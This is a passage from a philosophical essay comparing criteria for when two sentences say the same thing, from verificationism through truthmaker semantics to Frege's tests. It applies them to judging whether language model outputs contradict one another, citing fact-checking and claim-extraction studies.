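If *E* could be any claim, this criterion would be nearly the same as mutual entailment. Substituting *A* for *E* gives P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* | *A*) = 1, and substituting *B* gives P(*A* | *B*) = 1. The two criteria differ only because *E* has to be something a person could observe.

This version handles mathematics no better than mutual entailment does. The positivists held that mathematical truths are compatible with any experience, so no observation could count for one and against another, and by this standard they all have the same content.

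### Dummett and justification

The British philosopher Michael Dummett avoided that result by starting from proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, he held that understanding a sentence means being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. In mathematics, that evidence is a proof. We can prove that 1021 is prime by dividing it by each of the eleven primes up to 31 and finding a remainder every time. These divisions don't show that triangles have three sides, so the two claims have different contents.

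Outside mathematics, the evidence a speaker has now can justify two sentences that say different things. In Dummett's example, someone's intention to go to New York justifies both "I shall be in New York next week" and "I now intend to be in New York next week". But the two can't be swapped after "if". "If I am in New York next week, I shall meet my friends" is about being there, which a cancelled flight could prevent whatever the speaker now intends. Similarly, the same trials might justify both "That dose is safe" and "The trials so far indicate that the dose is safe", but if a later trial finds harm, only the first turns out to be false.

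A verificationist can reply that later evidence separates these pairs. Schlick regarded waiting as a legitimate way to verify a claim about the future. The criterion must then cover everything that would count for or against a sentence, including evidence nobody has yet. Putnam's *Reply to Dummett's Comment* gives another reason to look beyond present evidence. Outside mathematics, verification is "a property that may be lost", even for a claim as ordinary as "there is a table in the next room".

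### Quine's objection

The best-known objection comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The criterion compares the observations that would support or undermine each sentence, so it assumes that each sentence has such observations of its own.
2. A sentence yields predictions only in combination with other sentences, for example about the instruments and the surrounding conditions.
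3. If a prediction fails, something in the combination is false, but the observation does not determine what. We can keep any one sentence if we are willing to change enough of the others.
4. Observations therefore support or undermine whole bodies of theory.
5. So a single sentence has no verification conditions of its own, and the criterion has nothing to compare.

Suppose a patient takes a dose that a model called safe and then falls ill. We could conclude that the dose was unsafe, that the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, or that the patient already had an infection. Further tests could rule out some of these explanations, but each test relies on its own assumptions.

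Quine supports the argument with a failed project of Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle. Carnap tried to translate statements about the physical world into statements about immediate experience. His rules assigned qualities such as colours to points in space and time in whatever way gave the simplest overall picture that fitted experience. They therefore did not translate individual statements that a certain quality is at a certain point, and Carnap later abandoned the attempt.

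Quine allows that some sentences are closer to experience than others, but he means only that we are more inclined to revise them when experience conflicts with our beliefs. If we walked down Elm Street and saw no brick houses, we would give up the claim that there are brick houses there rather than revise physics.

### Dummett's reply

Dummett, in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, finds premise 3 credible for scientific theories whose terms get their meaning from the theory itself, but denies that it extends to language as a whole. Someone who says that a house is 225 yards away relies on many regularities, such as the rigidity of measuring rods, but does not hold them as hypotheses to revise if a measurement goes wrong. If these regularities failed altogether, we would lose the concept of distance and there would be "just no saying what we should say". When an observation conflicts with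 a theory, we ask which is more likely to be mistaken. Dummett thinks this question really is about likelihood, whereas on the holist's account we could ask only which sentence is more convenient to give up.

He also argues that holism makes communication mysterious. Two speakers could begin by accepting the same sentences and make the same observations, but revise their views differently and end up accepting very different sentences. A holist would have to count those sentences as equivalent, and the speakers would probably never discover that they did not really disagree. If language worked like this, nobody could find a model's contradictions by comparing its outputs one pair at a time.

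Dummett instead proposes explaining each sentence through simpler ones. To understand "*A* or *B*", we need to know what "or" means, what would verify *A* and what would verify *B*, but not the rest of the language. He admits that only a worked-out theory of this kind would refute holism conclusively. *The Justification of Deduction* (2001) argues that his version cannot explain both why deduction is valid and why it teaches us anything new. In *Holism, molecularity and truth* (1987), Tennant looks for a position between Dummett's and the holists'.

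Dummett's reply seems good enough for claims about capitals and launch dates. People broadly agree on what would settle them and rarely need to revise anything else. "That dose is safe" is more theoretical, because it depends on statistical methods and on a judgement about which risks are acceptable. Two people who use that sentence might accept different evidence for it, and it would then be hard to tell from the criterion whether they mean the same thing.

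### No test, and two tests

No evidence we could now obtain would favour the claim that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon over the claim that he had an odd number. If content depended on available evidence, the two claims would have the same content, yet a model that asserted both would contradict itself. Ayer's criterion of verifiability "in principle" does distinguish them, because someone on the spot could have counted. But the criterion then relies on observations that nobody can make any more, and it loses much of its practical appeal.

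The opposite problem arises when one claim has two independent tests. We can verify that a classroom contains thirty desks by counting them, or by seeing five rows of six and multiplying. If each method had its own content, "There are thirty desks" would have two different meanings. If the content included every possible method, we would need to know all of mathematics to understand the sentence fully, and holism would return.

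Dummett therefore distinguishes direct from indirect verification. Direct verification follows the structure of the sentence, which here means counting, and only this method determines the sentence's content. Multiplying is indirect, and it is legitimate because it shows what result counting would give.

This works well for numbers and logical words but is harder to apply elsewhere. Scientists can estimate the age of a wooden beam from its tree rings or its radioactive carbon, and neither method is obviously the direct one. Yet if the results differ, we conclude that at least one is wrong. That makes sense only if both methods test the same claim, so we seem able to recognise the claim without first choosing a method.

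### Splitting an answer into claims

Fact-checking programs have to identify claims before they can test them. Min and colleagues' FActScore (2023) checked a model's long answers by splitting them into "atomic facts", which *TriQua* (2026) describes as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Giving each fact its own verdict makes it easier to find a false sentence among many true ones, which a single verdict on the whole answer can hide.

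Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) divides "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim for each state, then notes that we could split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Smaller claims tend to lose more context, so most systems rewrite each claim to stand alone, a step called decontextualisation. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a language model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds presuppositions, and then checks that evidence could settle each resulting claim. TriQua instead keeps a small core claim and attaches qualifiers to it. For example, it attaches "2026" to "France has a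 population of 64.5 million", so a figure for an earlier year need not contradict it.

The dose pair needs this kind of rewriting. A fact-checker can't check "That dose is safe" until someone fills in the drug, the amount and the patient. If the two completed claims concern different patients, different evidence would settle them.

### How often the claim changes

Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test for missing context that is close to the verification criterion. They search for evidence on both an extracted claim and a version with as much context as possible, then check whether the verdicts differ. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete on its own, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and wrongly judge the claim false.

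They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to run four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify is their own method. The last two columns use evidence from Google.

| Method | Claims that did not follow from the source | Verdict changed with full context | Both supported, but the bare claim's evidence did not support the full one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 1.0% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| VeriScore | 0.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
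| SAFE | 3.4% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The best methods rarely produced outright misstatements, but missing context changed the verdict for about one claim in eight. The last column matters too, because two claims can both be true and still differ in content. A page about John Miller, an architect who designs buildings, might support "Miller has been described as an architect," even though the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Together, the last two columns show that about a fifth of the claims differed from their fuller versions when checked against evidence. Some of these differences may come from the search engine, which can return different pages for two wordings of the same claim.

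*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports more favourable results from a manual check. Of 410 extracted claims, one misstated its source and 13 could not be understood without context. The claims came from only 15 answers, and the check did not test whether missing context would change a verdict.

Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, none of them among the most capable, to paraphrase or rewrite sentences from science and radiology. The models changed the expressed certainty in 30% to 49% of cases on average, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one example, a radiologist had offered a lung disease as a possible explanation, and a model rewrote it as the definite cause. These were general rewriting tasks, and readers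 differ considerably in how they judge certainty, so the rates may not apply to fact-checking.

Some fact-checking systems deliberately remove hedges. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prompts a model to split text into claims that preserve negation, dates and quantities but omit hedges. This could create contradictions that were not in the original outputs. "That dose may be safe" leaves open that it is not, but without "may" it directly contradicts "That dose is not safe". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this problem by copying claims word for word, but a copied "that dose" still depends on its context.

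Failing to find support for a claim doesn't contradict it either. EvoTrustRAG labels a claim "contradicted" only if the evidence supports something incompatible with it, and otherwise allows "not enough information". Two outputs that both lack support may still be compatible.

### A model's reports about itself

Suppose a model tells one user "I enjoy these conversations" and another "I do not enjoy anything". People disagree about what would verify the first report. Some would look at behaviour, such as whether the model prolongs conversations it could end. Others would look inside the network at how it represents answers about its own experience, which researchers have studied. Others think only the experience itself, if there is any, could settle it.

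The Vienna Circle had a similar dispute about people. Schlick thought that private experience could verify some sentences, while Otto Neurath accepted only tests that others could share. If the method of verification determines a sentence's content, people who accept different tests for "I enjoy these conversations" give it different contents, so they are not disagreeing about whether it is true. That is hard to believe, because they seem to be arguing about which test is right for a single claim.

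If "I" and "enjoy" mean the same in both outputs, the second rules out the first, and we can see that without knowing how to test either. Yet Ayer's view implies that the two cannot contradict each other if no possible observation would bear on whether the model enjoys anything, because neither would then make a factual claim.

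## Same truthmakers: what else would make it true

Nobody can now find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, but we know that his having 100,000 hairs, or 100,002, or any other even number, would have made the claim true. Each of these is a possible truthmaker for the claim, a state of affairs that would make it true and is wholly relevant to its truth. Some philosophers think that two sentences have the same content if and only if they have exactly the same possible truthmakers.

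The word "possible" matters because one fact can make two claims true even when they differ in content. Suppose Ana is at the door. Her being there makes both "Ana is at the door" and "Someone is at the door" true. If Ben had come instead, only the second claim would have been true.

### States and their combinations

The philosopher Kit Fine did much to turn this idea into a formal theory, exact truthmaker semantics, which Jago sets out in *Truthmaker Semantics in Linguistics*. The theory starts from states, which usually settle only a few questions, whereas a possible world settles all of them. For example, the state of Ana being at the door settles whether anyone is there, but not what the weather is like. Any two states *s* and *t* have a fusion, written *s* ⊔ *t*, the larger state made up of just those two.

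An exact truthmaker contains nothing irrelevant to the claim it makes true. Suppose *a* is the state of Ana being at the door and *r* is the state of it raining. The combined state *a* ⊔ *r* guarantees that Ana is at the door, but the rain is irrelevant to that claim. So *a* ⊔ *r* is only an inexact truthmaker for the claim, meaning a state that has an exact truthmaker as a part.

Each simple sentence comes with a set of truthmakers and a set of falsemakers, the states that make it false. Three rules extend this to complex sentences:

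| Sentence | What makes it true | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| not *A* | Any falsemaker for *A* | Any truthmaker for *A* |
| *A* and *B* | Any fusion of a truthmaker for *A* with a truthmaker for *B* | Any falsemaker for *A* or for *B* |
| *A* or *B* | Any truthmaker for *A* or for *B* | Any fusion of a falsemaker for *A* with a falsemaker for *B* |

Under the rule for "and", the state *a* ⊔ *r* is an exact truthmaker for "Ana is at the door and it is raining", but not for either half of that sentence.

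### Rain, with or without wind

Compare two sentences:

1. It is raining.
2. It is raining and windy, or raining and not windy.

They are true in the same possible worlds, so each entails the other, and they have the same content by the test of mutual entailment. To find their truthmakers, let *r* be rain, *d* dry weather, *w* wind and *c* calm, and assume for simplicity that "it is raining" and "it is windy" each have one truthmaker and one falsemaker.

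The only truthmaker for sentence 1 is *r*. In sentence 2, the rule for "and" gives *r* ⊔ *w* for the first half and *r* ⊔ *c* for the second, and the rule for "or" collects them:

- truthmakers for sentence 1: {*r*}
- truthmakers for sentence 2: {*r* ⊔ *w*, *r* ⊔ *c*}

The sets have no member in common, because rain alone is not enough to make either half of sentence 2 true.

The falsemakers differ too. Sentence 1 has only *d*. The first half of sentence 2 is false if it is dry or calm, and the second half is false if it is dry or windy. Fusing one falsemaker from each half gives *d*, *d* ⊔ *w*, *d* ⊔ *c* and *w* ⊔ *c*. The last is an impossible state in which it is both windy and calm. Fine allows such states, which help to tell necessary falsehoods apart.

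If equivalent sentences linked by one of Bjerring and Schwarz's chains of trivial steps are to differ in content, some step must change the content. The example also shows which steps do. Swapping the halves of an "and" or removing a double negation keeps the truthmakers the same, but adding "and it is either windy or not" changes them, because they now include facts about the wind.

This only partly solves the problem, since chains of the permitted steps can still be long. For example, joining ten different sentences of the form "*A* or *B*" with "and" produces a sentence with the same truthmakers as a list of 1,024 alternatives, one for each way of choosing one side of each "or". Hardly anyone could see at a glance that the two are equivalent.

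### What a sentence is about

Unlike sentence 1, sentence 2 is partly about the wind. The philosopher Stephen Yablo calls this a difference in subject matter and builds a theory of content on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) explains that Yablo treats a subject matter as a question, which sorts possible worlds into groups by answer. For example, "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" groups together the worlds where the same person wrote the book. A world can belong to several groups when the question has several right answers, as "Where is there a good Italian restaurant in Amsterdam?" does.

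The reasons why a sentence is true or false determine its subject matter. Its full content consists of this subject matter and the set of worlds where the sentence is true. Sentences 1 and 2 are both true in all the rainy worlds. Those worlds form a single group for sentence 1, since it is true for the same reason in all of them, but they divide into windy and calm worlds for sentence 2.

Yablo's account uses only possible worlds, which is attractive if we are suspicious of impossible states, but this limits what he can distinguish. "Hobbes squared the circle" and "Daniel Nolan squared the circle" are about different people, but neither is true in any possible world, so there are no worlds to group differently for the two sentences.

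### Jago on saying the same thing

Jago (2016), in *Propositions as Truthmaker Conditions*, argues that a content is the set of its possible truthmakers. The set has to include states that do not obtain, or every false sentence would have the same, empty content. It also has to include groups. Any possible pug or group of pugs makes "there are pugs" true, but only a group makes "there are at least two pugs" true. Likewise, Ana's being at the door would make "someone is at the door" true, and so would Ben's, or both together.

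On this account, two people say the same thing if their sentences have the same possible truthmakers on that occasion. For example, when Anna says "my knitting is great", a friend can agree by saying "your knitting is great". Anna and Bob might argue over whether the planet in front of them is Hesperus or Phosphorus, and a bystander who knows that both are Venus could tell them they are saying the same thing. Jago agrees with the bystander and treats what Anna and Bob believe as a separate matter.

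The Twain pair is then a contradiction, because the same state, a particular man's birth in Missouri, makes "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" true and "Samuel Clemens was not born in Missouri" false.

Jago's main argument concerns sentences that are logically related. "It's cold and wet" seems to say the same as "It's wet and cold". But someone who says "Bertie is snuffling, and either he's snuffling or Lenny is sleeping" seems to say more than that Bertie is snuffling. Exact truthmakers give both results. If *b* is Bertie's snuffling and *l* is Lenny's sleeping, the short sentence's set of truthmakers is {*b*} and the long one's is {*b*, *b* ⊔ *l*}. Almost every other logic treats the short and long sentences as equivalent, including logics designed to keep premises relevant to conclusions.

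The same approach helps with mathematical mistakes such as "7 × 8 = 54", which conflicts with every other output on the possible-worlds view. With truthmakers, we could say that one output denies another only if its truthmakers are the other's falsemakers. "7 × 8 is not 54" would then deny the mistake, and "Paris is the capital of France" would not. But it is hard to say what the truthmakers in arithmetic are. Jago considers several candidates for an impossible state that would make "1 = 2" true, and expects his account to need "some dubious ontology". Until someone settles this, the criterion allows different theorems to have different contents but gives little help in deciding which ones do.

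### Whether the distinctions are real

According to a formal objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Cresswell and Stalnaker, necessarily equivalent contents (those true in exactly the same worlds) cannot differ at all.

1. The content of "not *C*" is the one that is true exactly when *C* is false.
2. *C* and *D* are false in the same worlds, so "not *C*" and "not *D*" have the same content.
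3. By the same reasoning, "not not *C*" and "not not *D*" have the same content.
4. Two negations cancel out, so *C* and *D* have the same content.

A defender of finer contents has to reject the first premise and hold that several contents can be true exactly when *C* is false. They must then explain how "not" picks one of them. Fine's rule explains this by having "not" swap the truthmakers with the falsemakers. The two rain sentences have different falsemakers, so their negations differ and the argument fails at step 2.

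Other critics accept that the sentences feel different but explain the feeling without a difference in content. Champollion's *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics* describes the standard explanation for "or". The inference from "It is raining" to "It is raining or the sun is shining" sounds wrong, but that may be because a speaker who uses "or" normally suggests that they don't know which half is true. The conclusion would then follow but be misleading to say. The same explanation could apply to the wind example. Someone who mentions the wind suggests that it matters to the conversation, much as someone who uses "indeed" in the capital pair suggests that they are confirming something.

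This explanation is harder to apply when the sentence is embedded in a longer one. If you watch Mary eat an ice cream, you see that she is eating it. You do not see that she is eating it and that John either has some chips or hasn't, since John may be nowhere in sight. What you see does not depend on what anyone would suggest by speaking. Commands show a similar pattern. "Post this letter!" seems to follow from "Stamp this letter and post it!", but "Post this letter or burn it!" does not seem to follow from "Post this letter!" The misleading suggestion may still come from the person *reporting* what you see, but showing this takes more argument than the simple case did.

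Timothy Williamson objects that the intuitions are unreliable. Most people accept "The proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white" and reject the reverse, and some philosophers conclude that the two halves differ in content. But most people also accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" and reject the reverse, although "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. He thinks we judge "because" sentences by asking whether the second half would be a good answer to "Why?", and familiar words make better answers. A theory that added distinctions to fit such judgements would be overfitted, like a curve that bends to pass through every faulty measurement.

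The vixen example does show that a feeling of difference is weak evidence by itself. A truthmaker theorist has to agree that the feeling misleads us there, because the same state makes Vera a vixen and a female fox. In *Hyperintensionality and Overfitting*, Berto replies with a simple theory on which a content is a set of worlds plus a topic, and argues that it escapes the objection. This seems to me a good reply in the wind case, because the judgement that only one of the sentences is about the wind does not depend on which would better answer "Why?", and because the theory covers many examples with a single rule about topics instead of overfitting to them.

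### How fine the distinctions should be

Those who accept truthmakers disagree about which sentences share them. Brast-McKie (2021), in *Identity and Aboutness*, agrees with Fine that "It is raining" and "It is raining, or both raining and snowing" differ in content, because only the second is partly about snow. But he rejects Fine's convexity condition, under which, if a small state and a larger state that includes it are both truthmakers for a sentence, so is every state in between.

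To illustrate the problem, Champollion uses the sentence "One or all of the children ate the cookie", said of three children. Its truthmakers are plausibly the three states in which one child ate the cookie alone and the state in which all three ate it together. Convexity adds the states in which two children ate it, which should not count as truthmakers.

Dropping convexity also causes a problem. "Ana will come, or Ben and Cleo will" seems to say the same as "Ana or Ben will come, and Ana or Cleo will come". Under the basic rules, Ana and Ben both coming is an exact truthmaker only for the second sentence, since Ben can make its first half true and Ana its second. Fine makes the two sentences match by requiring convexity and adding all fusions of truthmakers.

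There is a similar dispute about "not". Jago thinks "Either Cath doesn't like Dave or she doesn't like Ed" and "Cath doesn't like both Dave and Ed" clearly say the same thing. But in versions of the theory where the truthmakers for "not *A*" are the states that exclude the truthmakers for *A*, the second sentence can have truthmakers that the first lacks. Champollion thinks this difference arguably fits the linguistic evidence better.

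There may be no single correct answer to how finely we should distinguish what sentences say. Lois Lane can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is, so replacing one name with the other can change whether a claim about what she knows is true. The same replacement doesn't change whether a "because" claim is true. But some differences matter for "because" and not for "knows". Clark's loving the museum explains why the sentence "Clark loves the museum" is true, so "because" distinguishes the two, although Lois would know both or neither.

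We can leave these disputes open for most counts of contradictions. Necessarily equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same situations, so a later output that cannot be true together with one cannot be true together with the other. How finely we distinguish meanings matters more when we ask whether a model has repeated itself or when we check its mathematics.

### Vague and specific answers

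No published work appears to apply truthmaker semantics to the outputs of language models. The nearest is *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), in which a language model judges separately whether a simple claim is true and whether it is false, so the claim can come out as neither. The paper uses these verdicts in a logic called AC, for which Fine has given a truthmaker semantics. But the verdicts do not specify which states would make the claim true, and we need those states to compare two outputs.

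We can still apply the criterion by hand. In each of these invented pairs, one fact makes both outputs true:

| Vague output | Specific output | A fact that makes both true | What would make only the vague one true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mark Twain was born in Missouri." | "Mark Twain was born in Florida, Missouri." | His birth in the village of Florida | His birth in Hannibal, Missouri |
| "That dose has a side effect." | "That dose causes drowsiness." | Its causing drowsiness | Its causing only nausea |
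| "I can look up today's news." | "I can browse the web." | A working web browser | A news database and no browser |

A grader who marks both outputs in a pair as correct has established that each has at least one truthmaker that obtains. The outputs say the same thing only if all their possible truthmakers match, including those that do not obtain. If Twain had been born in Hannibal, the grader would have had to mark the first output correct and the second wrong, so the two outputs do not say the same thing.

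Mutual entailment also separates these pairs, because the specific output entails the vague one but not vice versa. Comparing truthmakers helps explain the difference and distinguishes two ways one output can go beyond another. In Fine's definition, one content contains another if every truthmaker for the first has a truthmaker for the second as a part, and every truthmaker for the second is part of a truthmaker for the first. "Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and it appeared in 1859" contains the content of "Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*", so a model that gives both outputs has repeated part of what it said. "Ana is at the door" does not contain the content of "Someone is at the door", because Ben's being there would make the second true but is not part of Ana's being there.

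Some tests of language models already grade vague answers as correct and record separately how informative they are. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, accept both "1961" and "August 4, 1961" as the date of Barack Obama's birth, but score the full date as more informative. They also asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, and the answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Any of these dates would make "He was born in 1958" true, but at most one of them can be right. All three were wrong, though the year was correct.

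Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to give a coarser answer when they were unsure of the details. For comparison, they took answers from models without this training about when famous people were born and died, and cut each answer back to a fixed level of detail. Ministral 3 3B, a small model, went from 38% correct to 75% when they kept nothing finer than the year. LFM2.5-1.2B, another small model, went from 14% to 87% when they kept only the century. The models themselves had not changed, but the shortened answers were right more often because more possible dates would make them true.

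Their second score takes this into account. If a correct answer leaves open *n* of the 365,000 days in a thousand years, it earns

1 − ln *n* / ln 365,000.

A correct full date scores 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century 0.18, while a wrong answer scores −1. LFM2.5's century-level answers were right 87% of the time but averaged only 0.03. In the formula, *n* is the number of days on which the event could have happened if the answer is true, so for dates the formula comes close to counting truthmakers.

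A consistency test that counts any two correct answers as agreement will treat "Twain was born in Missouri" and "Twain was born in Florida, Missouri" as the same assertion. It will then misjudge a later output such as "Twain was born in Hannibal, Missouri", which contradicts the second answer but is compatible with the first.

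## Frege's test: accepting one sentence while doubting the other

On Jago's account, two people looking at Venus say the same thing even if one calls it Hesperus and the other Phosphorus. Frege would have disagreed, because he thought two sentences differ in content if someone could understand both, accept one and doubt the other. His test is awkward to apply to a language model, because models often accept a claim in one wording and reject it in another.

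### Sense and reference

"Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative. Stalnaker's explanation was that we learn something about the words from the second sentence. Frege's explanation, published in 1892, distinguished a name's reference from its sense. The reference is the object, and the sense is the way the name presents it. "Hesperus" presents Venus as a bright body in the evening sky, and "Phosphorus" presents it as a bright body in the morning sky. Frege called the sense of a whole sentence a thought, and held that thoughts are what is true or false.

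*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Frege thought anyone "sufficiently familiar with the language" could grasp the sense of a name, so a sense is not a private mental image. Different names can also share a sense. In *Frege's Epistemic Criterion of Thought Individuation*, Hawkins (2022) counts four names, three senses and two objects in Frege's examples "this horse", "this nag", "the morning star" and "the evening star". "This horse" and "this nag" share a sense because Frege treated the contempt in "nag" as mere colouring and left it out of the thought. He did the same with "still" in "Alfred has still not come", which only hints that someone expects Alfred. "Indeed" in the capital pair would presumably count as colouring too.

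### Frege's criterion and Evans's

Frege stated his test in a manuscript from 1906, which Schellenberg (2012), in *Sameness of Fregean sense*, examines closely:

*A* and *B* express the same thought if and only if anyone who recognises *A* as true must at once recognise *B* as true, and vice versa.

Frege also required that both contents be easy to grasp and that neither contain a part that anyone who grasps it immediately recognizes as true. Without the second requirement, "An apple is an apple" and "If it is raining, it is raining" would express the same thought, because anyone who understands them accepts both.

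The philosopher Gareth Evans used a one-way version in 1982. Two contents differ if a rational person could coherently take different attitudes to them at one time. Branquinho, in *On the Individuation of Fregean Propositions*, points out that "different" needs care. Nobody disputes that a person cannot both have and lack one attitude to a single content, since that follows from the logic of identity. The version that does some work concerns attitudes that conflict, such as belief and disbelief, or belief and suspended judgement:

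*p* and *q* are different contents if a rational subject could take one attitude to *p* and a conflicting attitude to *q* at the same time.

The test is restricted to one subject at one time because two people can disagree about the same content, and one person can change their mind about it. Two people might disagree about whether a shop is open, and someone might believe on Monday that the Earth is flat and reject it on Tuesday. Branquinho would extend the test to different times, but only if the person keeps the earlier attitude until the later one begins. To use this extension on outputs from two conversations, we would have to find some attitude of the model's that lasts from one to the other.

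### Which subject, and how rational

Someone who speaks no German may be unsure whether a German sentence agrees with its English translation, so the test has to be limited to people who understand both sentences. This leaves open how well they must understand them. Hawkins gives the example of a child who agrees that sweeties are yummy but has no opinion on whether "confectionary is delectable". If we require enough understanding to exclude the child, we face the opposite problem, where the test treats different thoughts as the same. Nearly everyone who knows enough chemistry to understand "H₂O is a solvent" also knows that water is H₂O, and would move between that sentence and "Water is a solvent" without hesitation. Frege would still have to say that the thoughts differ, since it took a discovery to connect them.

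Hawkins concludes that the test should not depend on what people happen to know or how fast they think. He proposes that *A* and *B* express the same thought if and only if it is trivial that *A* is true exactly when *B* is, where a trivial judgement is one that adds nothing to anyone's knowledge. By this test, "The Greeks defeated the Persians" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks" correctly count as expressing the same thought. But the test is only as clear as the notion of adding to knowledge, which Hawkins admits is elusive.

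People who understand both sentences can still be tired, drunk or distracted. Schellenberg deals with this by asking what a person is committed to, whatever they actually do. On her criterion, two sentences have the same sense if and only if:

1. anyone who understands both and takes one to be true (or false) is rationally committed to taking the other to be true (or false) as well; and
2. understanding one is "constitutively connected" to understanding the other.

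The second condition separates the apple sentence from the rain sentence, since we can understand either one without understanding the other. The first condition covers a learner of English who accepts "That is the horse ridden by the Queen" but hesitates when "steed" replaces "horse". The learner is committed to the "steed" sentence without realising it.

Speaks, in *Individuating Fregean sense*, asks why someone who doubts that the racehorse Secretariat is a steed would break a rational commitment when someone who doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus would not. Neither person has to be irrational in any ordinary sense. If we say that only the doubt about Secretariat breaks a commitment, our reason seems to be that "horse" and "steed" have the same sense while "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do not, but that is what the criterion was meant to establish.

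Appealing to an ideally rational subject is circular in a similar way, because an ideal subject would have to be one who is never unsure whether two sentences with the same content have the same truth value. On the rival Millian view, named after John Stuart Mill, a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence's content. A Millian can therefore say that "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" have the same content, and that ordinary people who accept the first while doubting the second are not ideal subjects. Frege's criterion is then compatible with the view it was supposed to refute.

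Speaks also argues that we need to know which sentences share a content before we can run the test. He borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and does not realise that they are the same man. "Paderewski is Paderewski" could be news to Peter, though it is trivial to his better-informed friend Paul, so the test must apply to particular uses of a sentence. But when we ask whether an ancient astronomer could have doubted our sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus", we are imagining him using a different sentence that matches ours. We can draw conclusions about our sentence from his doubts only if a match guarantees the same content, and in that case we already had a criterion of sameness before running the test.

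This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who wants to define sameness of content by the test, and Branquinho concedes something close to it when he says that his principle only confirms verdicts we already have from some other theory of content. The problem is less serious if we only want evidence about a pair of sentences and are willing to rely on everyday judgements about who is using words in the same way. Speaks objects that Frege's followers cannot rely on those judgements, because they have to reject some of them. Peter and Paul can talk about Paderewski's concerts one day and his politics the next, apparently using the name in the same way throughout, yet on Frege's view at least one of them must have switched senses.

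### Frege's other criterion

In December 1906 Frege gave the philosopher Edmund Husserl a different criterion in a letter. Two sentences express the same thought if we can use the laws of logic alone to derive a contradiction from the assumption that one is true and the other false. He again set aside sentences with self-evident parts. This criterion doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, and it is close to mutual entailment, with entailment limited to what follows by logic alone.

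Most commentators treat the letter as a slip. Sander (2016), in *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit*, argues that the letter contains Frege's official view, and that Frege's remarks about what people would accept only illustrate that view by describing ideal thinkers. If Sander is right, many of the difficulties about tired or ignorant subjects would disappear.

Hawkins thinks the logical criterion gives wrong results in both directions. Frege believed that arithmetic was part of logic, so the criterion would give "2² = 4" and "2 + 2 = 4" the same sense, though he wrote elsewhere that their senses differ. It would also give "This dog howled" and "This cur howled" different senses, because no law of logic connects the two nouns. The two criteria do agree on the Twain pair, because nobody can learn that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens from logic alone or just by understanding the names.

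### If every failure marked a difference in content

If we take a language model as the subject, the test seems to show that models never contradict themselves:

1. If a subject accepts one sentence and rejects another, the first sentence and the denial's target differ in content.
2. Changing a name, the word order or the phrasing can make a model reject a claim that it otherwise accepts.
3. So sentences that differ even slightly in wording can differ in content.
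4. A model contradicts itself only if it asserts a content and the denial of that same content.
5. Our evidence that it has done so is that it accepts a claim in one place and rejects it in another. By premise 1, this is evidence of two contents.
6. So nothing a model says could show that it has contradicted itself.

With random sampling, a model may answer "Yes" to a question on one run and "No" to exactly the same question on another. Frege's test would then give the even stranger result that the claim differs in content from itself.

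The usual reply is that premise 1 misstates the test. Evans asked what a rational person could coherently think, and Frege asked what anyone who grasped both sentences must accept. Neither asked what a particular subject does on a particular occasion. If an accountant adds the same column twice and gets different totals, she has made an arithmetic error, and the totals are no evidence that the column has two meanings. Likewise, a model's failure to carry a fact from one sentence to another would be evidence that the sentences differ in meaning only if the model had understood both, considered them together and reasoned well.

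Speaks's objection applies here too, since we could protect any verdict about content by declaring the model less than ideal whenever it disagreed. We need an independent way to tell a lapse from a reasonable doubt. One option is to look at what removes the disagreement. The accountant only needs to check the sum again, but the ancient astronomer needs to learn something about the sky. If a model's disagreement disappears when it is given both sentences together or time to reason, it was probably a lapse. If the disagreement remains until someone supplies a further fact, a Fregean has some reason to see two senses. A Millian could describe that fact as information about how people use the names, so this check does not settle their dispute, but it does at least stop the argument at premise 1.

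### Changing only the name

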